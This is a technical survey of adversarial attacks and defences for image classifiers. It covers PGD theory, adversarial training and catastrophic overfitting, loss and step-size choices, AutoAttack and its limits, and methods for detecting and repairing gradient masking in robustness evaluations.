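Proofs about PGD cover much simpler networks than the ones researchers attack. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) studies an untrained two-layer network with random weights, a smooth activation function, a squared-error loss and a small ℓ2 budget. If the network is wide enough and the step size η is small enough, PGD comes close to a local maximum of the loss with high probability, within a constant multiple of 1/η² steps. The proof does not show that this is the global maximum.

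The required width grows as d^(5/2), where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the required width is about 520 million hidden units before any constant factor. Deng and colleagues also found that the local maxima are more tightly concentrated when the inputs and budget are scaled down together. They think this partly explains why the losses clustered in the restart experiment.

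In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023), Mianjy and Arora analyzed PGD on two-layer networks with two possible labels and leaky ReLU activations, which multiply negative values by a fixed factor and leave positive ones alone. They proved that if some perturbation within an ℓ2 budget makes the network wrong by a large enough margin, PGD finds one that is nearly as good. The number of steps grows in proportion to 1/ϵ, where ϵ is the permitted shortfall. The proof does not require random weights or a particular width.

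The proof needs a different loss in the attack. Let z be the network's score multiplied by the true label, +1 or −1, so that z is positive when the prediction is correct. The usual loss, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is nearly flat when z is large, so an attacker who follows the raw gradient hardly moves an image that the network classifies correctly and confidently. Mianjy and Arora instead maximise −log(1 + eᶻ), which is steep when z is large. With two labels, both losses are highest where z is lowest, so they have the same best perturbation. Their gradients differ only by a positive factor, so they also give the same sign step, but the choice of loss matters here because the proof covers PGD with raw gradient steps.

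Mianjy and Arora also proved that adversarial training as a whole succeeds on their network, but only for data that a straight boundary can separate by a margin larger than the perturbation budget. They note that a linear classifier would be enough for such data. Earlier proofs about adversarial training assumed access to the optimal attack. None of these results shows that PGD with sign steps finds the worst perturbation for a trained deep image classifier.

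### Adversarial training step by step

Adversarial training alternates between the two halves of the min-max problem. On CIFAR-10, each round of Mądry and colleagues' version goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Give each image a random perturbation within the budget of 8/255, then run seven PGD steps of size 2/255 against the current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
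4. Move the weights a little against that gradient, as in ordinary training.
5. Discard the perturbations and go on to the next batch.

Adversarial training needs new perturbations at every step because the weights have changed. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in using several random starts per image, since each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up. Each step needs seven forward and backward passes for the attack and one to update the weights, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

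### Danskin's theorem

In the third step, the trainer treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. A theorem that John Danskin published in 1967 justifies this under certain conditions. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in S. If the gradient of L with respect to θ is continuous, S is compact (for the usual budgets, closed and bounded), and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

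∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

For example, let the loss be 2θδ − δ², with θ small enough that the best δ is within the budget. The best δ equals θ, so the maximum loss is φ(θ) = θ², which has gradient 2θ. Differentiating the loss with respect to θ while holding δ fixed gives 2δ, which is also 2θ at the best δ.

Real networks break these conditions. ReLU activations and max-pooling layers have points with no derivative. Mądry and colleagues reply that these points take up no volume, so training should never land on one in practice. More seriously, PGD may stop at a local maximum. They answer that this is still the highest point in some smaller set S′, so the training step lowers the worst loss within S′. But the worst loss elsewhere in S may rise. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply for this reason,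 and relies on the success of adversarial training in practice, at least against the norm used in training.

Mądry and colleagues claimed in a corollary that when several perturbations tie for the worst, a small step against the gradient at any one of them lowers φ, as long as that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) gives a counterexample.

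When two perturbations tie for the highest loss, a gradient step that lowers the loss for one can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, both starting at zero, and two perturbations give losses of 1 + a + 2b and 1 + a − 2b. Both losses start at 1. The gradient of the first loss is (1, 2), so a descent step on it with step size 0.1 moves the weights to (−0.1, −0.2). The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second, and therefore the worst-case loss, rises to 1.3. A smaller step still raises the worst-case loss, but by less.

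The corollary's proof shows that φ rises when the weights move along the gradient, and its conclusion is that φ must fall when they move the other way. That inference holds for a smooth function but fails at a kink, where φ can rise in both directions. Exact ties between maxima may be rare, but many maxima in the restart experiment had nearly equal losses, and a step of ordinary size could lower one and raise another. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the same flaw, in which making a network less sensitive to one adversarial example can leave it more sensitive to others of the same input.

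Latorre et al. propose computing several adversarial examples per image and combining their gradients into a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. In the two-weight case, averaging the gradients gives (1, 0), and a step of 0.1 in the opposite direction lowers both losses to 0.9. On CIFAR-10, their method raised robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training did better on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values within the network. Latorre et al. say that current theory cannot explain this result.

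*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that adversarial training may never converge, even for a linear classifier, if the attacker and trainer take turns making their best response to each other. The same game has a unique equilibrium, where the classifier is robust. Trainers of deep networks take small steps instead of full best responses, so the proof doesn't show that their training fails. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily throughout training.

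### The CIFAR-10 results of 2017

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network in three ways and tested each version at 8/255:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Perturbed by FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Perturbed by 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points and raised accuracy under PGD from almost nothing to 45.8%. A narrower network reached only 79.4% on clean images and 43.7% under PGD. Mądry and colleagues concluded that robust classification needs a larger network, because the decision boundary has to avoid a whole box around each image, not just a single point. On MNIST, their smallest networks gave every image the same label after PGD training.

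The larger MNIST network in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack, at ε = 0.3, but part of its success depends on the dataset. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each acting as a brightness threshold. A threshold removes small changes to dark pixels, which works well on digits that are almost entirely black and white. When such thresholds were built into networks by hand, PGD still fooled those networks on every test image.

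### Why training on one-step attacks can collapse

The network trained on FGSM images classified them better than clean images but failed completely under PGD. FGSM takes one step to the edge of the budget without evaluating the points in between. Training can therefore lower the loss where that step ends and leave it high elsewhere. The two-pixel example was similar, with FGSM overshooting the peak.

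One-step training remains attractive because it takes little compute. It can work well for many epochs (passes through the training set) and then suddenly fail, which is known as catastrophic overfitting. In one run, Pan trained a ResNet-18 network with FGSM on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. The training loss did not reveal the failure because the network still resisted FGSM.

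Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two successive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. More frequent measurements showed the cosine declining over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. Accuracy under a weak test, three PGD steps of 2/255, rose to 86%, so that test would have missed the failure.

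To see why training did not recover, Pan compared the weights with their exponential moving average, a running average that gives recent weights more influence. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. The training loss is nearly the same for both sets of weights, so its gradient does little to push the weights back.

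Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their average when accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. This fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Pan therefore combined resets with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. Mean accuracy under AutoAttack with resets was 50.45%, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights, which took about twice as long. Because there were only four such runs, Pan calculates that the true collapse rate with resets could still be as high as 53%.

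Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, looks at the training images instead. Some one-step perturbations are abnormal in that they fail to mislead the network. Training on them distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them. Suppressing them prevented the collapse in Lin's experiments. This account of how the attack stops working complements Pan's explanation of why training does not correct the problem.

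Training on multi-step PGD has a milder problem called robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows it in a ResNet-18 trained with 10-step PGD. Robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first reduction in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then falls significantly over later epochs. Keeping the weights from the best epoch avoids most of this drop.

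### Robust accuracy today and its cost

A network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first. An ordinary network on the leaderboard scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack.

Much of the progress since 2017 has come with larger networks and more data. Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 real ones. Among entries that use the WideResNet-70-16 network, one from 2020 without extra data reaches 57.14%, and one from 2023 with 50 million synthetic images reaches 70.69%. Training methods also changed between those years, so the extra images may not account for the whole difference.

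A network can score higher under AutoAttack without being more robust. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to that operation lowers the score to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network, and RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites such adapted attacks to discourage people from designing defences only to resist AutoAttack.

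Two papers from 2026 report different ranges of robust accuracy because they cover different models. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, selected ten RobustBench networks with scores from 43.21% to about 71%, leaving out the top three. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, included all 98 robust CIFAR-10 entries for this budget, which range from 0% to 75.28% under AutoAttack and average 53.44%. A figure caption in Bunzel's paper gives the range as 27–64%, which contradicts the paper's highest score.

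Bunzel mainly examines the loss of clean accuracy. The 98 networks average 87.49% on clean images, 12.01 points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.50%. Part of that difference comes from network design. The average gap is 7.59 points when the networks are compared with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and 7.92 for the 41 networks with an exact match. The ten most robust networks are 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier, but their error rate on clean images is still 6.35%, nearly 13 times that classifier's 0.5%.

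## Choosing the loss, step size, iterations and restarts

Someone who runs PGD has to choose the loss to maximise, the step size, the number of steps and the number of random starts. A poor choice makes the attack miss harmful perturbations within the budget, so the network looks more robust than it is.

### Step size

K steps of size α can move a pixel at most Kα, so Kα has to be at least ε. The seven steps of 2/255 that Mądry and colleagues used in training add up to 14/255 for a budget of 8/255, which leaves room for a pixel to start on the wrong side of its clean value or to change direction. Seven steps still fall slightly short for a pixel that starts at its lower limit and has to reach its upper limit, 16/255 away.

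Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran into this problem with a small neural network that sorts network traffic into normal and hostile. They rescaled the input features to a standard deviation of 1 and averaged the network's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30. Ten steps of PGD did less damage than the single step of FGSM. They then varied the step size:

| Attack | Step size | Furthest a feature can move | Average accuracy |
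|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the whole budget | 0.30 | 0.713 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.05 | 0.30 (the limit) | 0.679 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.10 | 0.30 (the limit) | 0.674 |

At the original step size of 0.01, ten PGD steps could cover at most 0.1, a third of the largest perturbation budget of 0.3. Ten steps can cover that whole budget only if the step size is at least 0.03. PGD overtook FGSM at a step size somewhere between 0.02 and 0.05.

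Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10, so they easily cover a budget of 0.033 and fall short only when the budget exceeds 0.10. The same would happen with images. Rajhans and Khawarev instead argue that projection holds the small steps back when the budget is small, and that the effect is specific to normalised tabular data. They recommend setting α to ε/K separately for each budget. This removes the shortfall but leaves no slack, since a feature that takes one step in the wrong direction can no longer reach the limit.

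Steps can also be too long. If α is 2ε, a sign step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one of its two limits, wherever it was before. The attack then tries only the corners of the box and misses any maximum inside it, such as the one at b = 0.1 in the two-pixel example.

A step of ε/4 is a reasonable default. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compared steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum, which adds part of the previous move to the current one. Of these six versions, ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, ε/4 is 2/255, the size Mądry and colleagues had used.

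### Iterations and restarts

The full results for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network separate the effect of longer runs from that of more starts:

| Steps | Random starts | Forward-backward pairs per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The attack that used the most computation caused a 10.7% error rate, compared with 6.8% for the one that used the least. Starting from that smallest attack, lengthening the run was more efficient than adding restarts. Longer runs lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for two and a half times the computation, while going from one start to 20 lowered it by 2.8 points for 20 times the computation. Longer runs may help partly because they can move pixels farther. Forty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.4, but a pixel that starts at one limit of its allowed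 range is 0.6 from the other.

Extra steps stop helping once the loss levels off. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on four adversarially trained networks, using seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few steps except when the step size was extremely small, and those runs did not reach a higher loss. An attack with 1,000 steps may be no stronger than one with 50, so the number of steps alone is a weak indicator of an attack's strength.

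*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used a typical current setting on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The attack took 20 steps of ε/4 from each of three random starts, and the loss levelled off before the last step. In single runs on two adversarially trained networks, the average loss curves looked similar even though the networks' robust accuracies differed substantially. A flat loss curve is a sign that a run has finished, but the curve is a poor guide to how robust the network is.

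To combine restarts, the tester counts an image as robust only if the attack fails from every start. Suppose one run breaks images 1 and 2 in a set of ten, and another breaks images 2 and 3. Each run alone gives 80% accuracy, but combining them gives 70%. Reporting the average of the runs, or the single best run, would overstate robustness.

Restarts work well on images that a single run breaks fairly often. If each start has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent starts succeeds is 88%. If each start has a 1% chance, that falls to 18%.

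For such images, aiming each run at a different wrong class can help more than restarting from random points. Croce and Hein compared five random restarts of an untargeted attack with nine targeted runs, each aimed at a different wrong class. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted runs gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. One CIFAR-10 network had 48.41% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted runs. Nine runs take more computation than five, but four extra runs are unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better.

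*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) replaces uniformly random starting points with starting directions adapted to the network under attack. On one defence, this lowered accuracy under PGD from 52.98% to 38.08%. On three others, though, it changed accuracy by about one percentage point or less, and a tester can't know in advance which kind of network they have.

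### The loss

An attacker wants the model to predict a wrong label, but the predicted label doesn't change until the image crosses a decision boundary, so it provides no gradient to follow. PGD therefore maximises a substitute loss. This is usually cross-entropy, which fails badly on some networks because of the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

Suppose a network gives an image the logits (5, 2, 0), and the first class is correct. The probabilities are about 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the three logits, with these weights:

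(p₁ − 1, p₂, p₃) ≈ (−0.053, 0.047, 0.006)

A step along this gradient lowers the true class's logit and raises the others. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the network's decision on any image, because the largest logit is still the largest. But the second probability is now e⁻³⁰⁰, about 10⁻¹³⁰. The 32-bit numbers that networks normally use can't represent a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so this probability becomes zero, and the first becomes exactly 1. All three weights are then zero, and because the sign of zero is zero, PGD never moves the image.

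With milder scaling, the computed gradient can point in the wrong direction instead of being zero. If the logits are (50, 20, 0), the second probability is about 10⁻¹³, which a 32-bit number can represent. But the first probability rounds to 1, so its weight in the gradient, p₁ − 1, becomes zero. The computed gradient still raises the rival class's logit but no longer lowers the true class's logit, so some pixels may move the wrong way. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) identify both kinds of error as a main reason why PGD with cross-entropy overestimates robustness.

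Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a published CIFAR-10 defence. With its original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD hardly lowered accuracy. Simply dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work much better. Yu and colleagues attacked the same network with 100 steps of PGD and several losses. The network's accuracy was 79.12% under cross-entropy and 40.07% under the Carlini–Wagner loss.

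Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's loss is the highest wrong logit minus the true logit. It is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. Croce and Hein proposed another loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides this difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the true class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the example, the three losses are:

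| Loss | Logits (5, 2, 0) | Logits (500, 200, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.055 | 0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | −3 | −300 |
| DLR | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Rescaling the logits changes the value of the Carlini–Wagner loss but not the direction of its gradient, so a sign step stays the same. Croce and Hein point out that a more extreme rescaling could cause numerical problems. The DLR loss avoids these because it is a ratio of logit differences, so the scale cancels out.

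The division also changes which images score highest. The logits (5, 4, 3) and (5, 4, 0) both have a Carlini–Wagner loss of −1, but their DLR losses are −0.5 and −0.2. DLR is higher when one other class has a logit close to the true class's and the rest are much lower. The formula needs at least three classes. For targeted attacks, the denominator uses the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits instead of the third-highest. Otherwise, an attack that targeted the third-highest class would have a constant loss of −1 and no gradient.

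Croce and Hein found that, across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the Carlini–Wagner loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better. The choice of loss made little difference under ℓ2. Cross-entropy is still worth running because it sometimes beats the others. For example, a 40-step attack on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network left 93.2% accuracy with cross-entropy and 94.0% with the Carlini–Wagner loss.

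Yu and colleagues try to repair cross-entropy by dividing the logits by the gap between the top two before computing the loss. They treat that gap as a constant when they differentiate. In the example, (500, 200, 0) becomes about (1.67, 0.67, 0), which causes no numerical problems. They also derive a second scaling factor, recomputed at every step, that minimises the worst-case rounding error. This factor hardly matters in practice, lowering accuracy on one large CIFAR-10 network from 65.96% to 65.95%.

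Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, define the loss as the highest wrong-class probability minus the true class's probability. Its gradient is a weighted mixture of the gradients for an untargeted and a targeted cross-entropy attack. They report that an attack using this loss consistently outperformed other single attacks on 29 of the most robust networks on RobustBench. The loss still uses probabilities, so its gradient would also vanish for the logits (500, 200, 0).

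### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) so that the tester sets only the number of steps. The attack begins with long steps that explore the whole allowed set and shortens them when progress stalls.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε. At each step, it computes where ordinary PGD would put the image. It then moves the image 75% of the way there, adds 25% of the previous move, and projects the result back into the budget. For example, if ordinary PGD would raise a pixel by 4 and the previous move lowered it by 4, the pixel rises by 3 − 1 = 2. This damps the back-and-forth movement that long steps tend to cause.

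APGD decides whether to halve the step size only at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The early intervals are longer to allow time for exploration. APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since then.

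The first rule would catch the two-pixel run in which b alternated between 0.04 and 0.14, because only half of those steps raised the loss. The second rule catches longer cycles, such as one in which the loss climbs for four steps and drops back on the fifth. In that cycle, 80% of the steps raise the loss, but the attack makes no lasting progress.

After halving the step size, APGD continues from the image with the highest loss so far. Three halvings reduce the step from 2ε to ε/4, and later ones allow finer adjustments. When the tester allows more steps, APGD explores for longer, so its loss rises more slowly but ends higher.

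Croce and Hein compared APGD on each of the 43 networks with whichever of the six fixed-step versions of PGD did best on that network. This gave fixed-step PGD an advantage, because they picked the version after seeing the results. APGD still did better on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 35 with the DLR loss. Most of the networks on which it did worse had gradient masking, and steps of 2ε worked best on them.

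With cross-entropy, APGD was slightly stronger on average than PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4, lowering robust accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00%. Switching APGD's loss to DLR lowered the average further, to 48.53%. A tester who already uses a sensible step size can therefore expect to gain more from trying a second loss than from automating the step size, although part of this difference comes from networks on which cross-entropy fails almost completely.

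### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein fixed all the settings of AutoAttack's four attacks so that a tester can't weaken the test by accident, or tune it for one network and not another. The four attacks are:

- APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, for one run of 100 steps.
- APGD with targeted DLR, for 100 steps against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes.
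- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also with nine targets.
- Square Attack, the random search, with 5,000 queries of the network's output scores.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Two attacks that reduce accuracy by similar amounts may succeed on different images, so using both can be stronger than using either alone.

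Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test over 50 networks from 35 papers. Of the 49 networks that do not use randomness, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 network fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, well below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network. The remaining network's developers had used 180 restarts of 200 steps, and their reported accuracy was 0.03 points below AutoAttack's result. For randomised defences, AutoAttack averages the gradient over 20 passes, and it lowered the reported accuracy by more than 10 points in seven of nine tests.

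The separate results show why one attack is not enough. APGD with cross-entropy left one network at 89.48% accuracy, while targeted DLR reduced it to zero. Targeted DLR was the most reliable attack, never more than 12 points behind the best one on any network. Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, was the strongest on MNIST. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, one of those that had supported the first-order conjecture, to 88.56%, while both versions of APGD left it at 90.57%.

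### Where AutoAttack falls short

Croce and Hein described AutoAttack as a minimum test, and later results support that description. AutoAttack lowered one network's reported robust accuracy from 52.4% to 18.50%. *RobustBench* then lowered it to 7.40% by running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, since this suggests that the gradients are unreliable.

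A network can pass that check and still have an inflated score. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a randomised classifier that kept 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's version for randomised networks. Square Attack left accuracy at 81.81%, so it did not reveal the inflation. But when they ran PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 and transferred the images to the classifier, accuracy fell to 70.59%, so an attack with no access to the classifier's gradients did better than one with full access. They therefore do not treat the AutoAttack score as a worst case.

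Newer attacks can also find more errors on non-randomised networks. Talluri cites Margin Decomposition, which beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It addresses a weakness of losses that subtract one logit from another. When one term's gradient is much larger than the other's, the sign step mostly follows it, even where that is a poor direction. Margin Decomposition first maximises one term alone and then the full loss, alternating between the two terms across restarts. Xie and colleagues use the same two stages with their probability loss.

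Xie and colleagues also complain that running AutoAttack often takes longer than training the network. "Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack" combines its adapted starting directions with a rule for dropping images during the run, and reports lower robust accuracy than existing attacks in every case with about a tenth of the iterations. On one large CIFAR-10 network, a single 100-step run with Yu and colleagues' loss left 65.95% accuracy, compared with 65.87% under AutoAttack.

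Single runs are risky replacements, however. On a network trained with a method called MMA, Yu and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to 47.05%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 39.76%. The difference may come from the choice of targets. On another MMA-trained network, Croce and Hein's untargeted DLR attack reduced accuracy to 50.26%, and the targeted version reduced it to 41.74%.

Talluri also describes a screening score that measures how well a network's internal features separate the classes and takes about a thirtieth of the time of an attack. It can help a developer decide which of many networks to test properly, but it finds no adversarial examples and so puts no upper bound on robustness. Its designers validated it only on convolutional networks.

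*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) makes the opposite complaint, that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong. It leaves such clear traces in the spatial frequencies of the attacked images that a simple detector catches nearly all of them. This is a fair objection to treating the leaderboard as a forecast of real attacks, but a weaker argument for relying on the detector, because AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detection and a real attack could be.

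### A default protocol

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a widely used 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which asks testers to adapt the attack to the defence, use several kinds of attack, and check that each has converged. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow this advice could get the evaluation wrong, so it helps to begin with fixed settings. For an image classifier, a sensible default is:

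1. Fix the norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge before running anything.
2. Run PGD with momentum for 20 steps of ε/4 from three random starts, once with cross-entropy and once with DLR. Save the best image from each run.
3. Repeat with 100 steps and more starts. If accuracy keeps falling, the first attack had not converged, and the tester should continue until it settles.
4. Run the standard version of AutoAttack on the whole test set, and read its warnings.
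5. Try images transferred from other networks and at least one attack designed for this particular defence.
6. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack in steps 2 to 5.

The second step takes 120 forward-backward pairs per image, so a developer can run it often. The full protocol is for results that other people will rely on.

A report should give the loss, step size, number of steps and number of starts for every attack, along with the network's clean accuracy and the software version used. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results. It found five programming errors, and many implementations returned the last image of a run instead of the best. *AttackBench* counts forward and backward passes instead of steps, since some attacks use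 several passes per step. It also plots accuracy against the perturbation budget, which gives more information than a single figure at 8/255.

Reporting results separately for each attack helps readers spot problems they could miss in a combined score. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports accuracy at increasing numbers of steps and under each attack in AutoAttack. Accuracy should fall or stay level as the number of steps increases, and Square Attack should usually reduce accuracy less than the gradient attacks do.

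Testers who can't run the full procedure should say what they left out. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* omits FAB, uses 40 steps instead of 100, and tests a fixed quarter of the test images. It discloses all three changes and estimates that its scores are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. Small samples also make scores less precise. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* tests 1,024 images per network, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points at 50% accuracy. A half-point difference between two defences, which might separate neighbours on a leaderboard, would be well within sampling error.

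## How to tell when the attack has failed

A network may still classify an image correctly under attack either because no perturbation within the budget would fool it or because the attack didn't find one that would. Both cases count equally toward measured robust accuracy, so a network with 60% accuracy under PGD may be robust on all of the images it classified correctly or on none of them.

Gradient masking can make a network look robust when PGD has only failed to find a way to fool it. Suppose a network rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before doing anything else. Its output changes only when a pixel crosses a rounding threshold, so the input gradient is zero between thresholds and PGD has no direction to follow. Moving the right pixels across a threshold could still fool the network as easily as if it did no rounding.

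*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that anyone claiming robustness has to show that no attack works, and that a single working attack refutes the claim. Failed attacks can't show that no attack works, so testers also look for evidence that the attacks themselves went wrong.

### Broken gradients and how to repair them

Gradient masking can arise during training, as it did in the network that resisted FGSM but failed against PGD. Athalye and colleagues studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They identified three kinds of broken gradient and a method for overcoming each.

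Gradients are shattered when they don't exist or are wrong. The cause may be an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or a numerical problem, such as very large logits. A defence called thermometer encoding shatters gradients by replacing each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. A slight change in the pixel usually doesn't change the string.

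The repair is to run the real network forwards and use a differentiable stand-in for the troublesome part on the way back. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a preprocessing step g returns something close to its input, the simplest stand-in is a function that changes nothing, which has a derivative of 1. The attacker then uses

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

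where f is the rest of the network. For example, let g round to the nearest tenth and let f square the result. At x = 0.33 the true derivative is zero. BPDA gives 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, close to the 0.66 that the attacker would get without rounding. Following it upwards takes x past 0.35, where the output jumps from 0.09 to 0.16.

For thermometer encoding, the stand-in for the k-th of l entries is min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), which increases with x wherever the true entry is 1. It belongs only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used stand-ins in both directions, the attacks became many times weaker or stopped working, presumably because they were then attacking a different network. BPDA often needs extra steps because each gradient is slightly inaccurate.

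Random gradients come from defences that randomise the image or the network each time it runs. Suppose a pixel's gradient is 4 on half of the runs and −2 on the other half. The average is 1, so the pixel should go up, but an attacker who uses a single run moves it the wrong way half the time. Averaging ten runs gives the right sign about 83% of the time. This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and it works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. It multiplies the computation for each step by the number of runs.

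Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence passes the image through a long loop before classifying it, for instance to clean it up. Back-propagation multiplies the gradient by some factor for each round. After 1,000 rounds, a factor of 0.8 shrinks the gradient to about 10⁻⁹⁷ of its original size, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point, and a factor of 1.2 makes it too large to store.

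The attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by changing variables. Suppose the loop pulls every point onto a circle and leaves points already on the circle alone. The attacker describes a point by its angle z, as x = (cos z, sin z), and searches over z. Every candidate is then already on the circle, so the loop has no effect and the attacker can leave the loop out of the gradient. In general, the attacker needs a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The perturbation budget still applies to x.

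### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack has not worked properly.

1. A one-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack. The longer attack should search better, so it has probably become stuck. It may also have a poor step size, as in the network-traffic tests of Rajhans and Khawarev, so the tester should check the settings before blaming the network.
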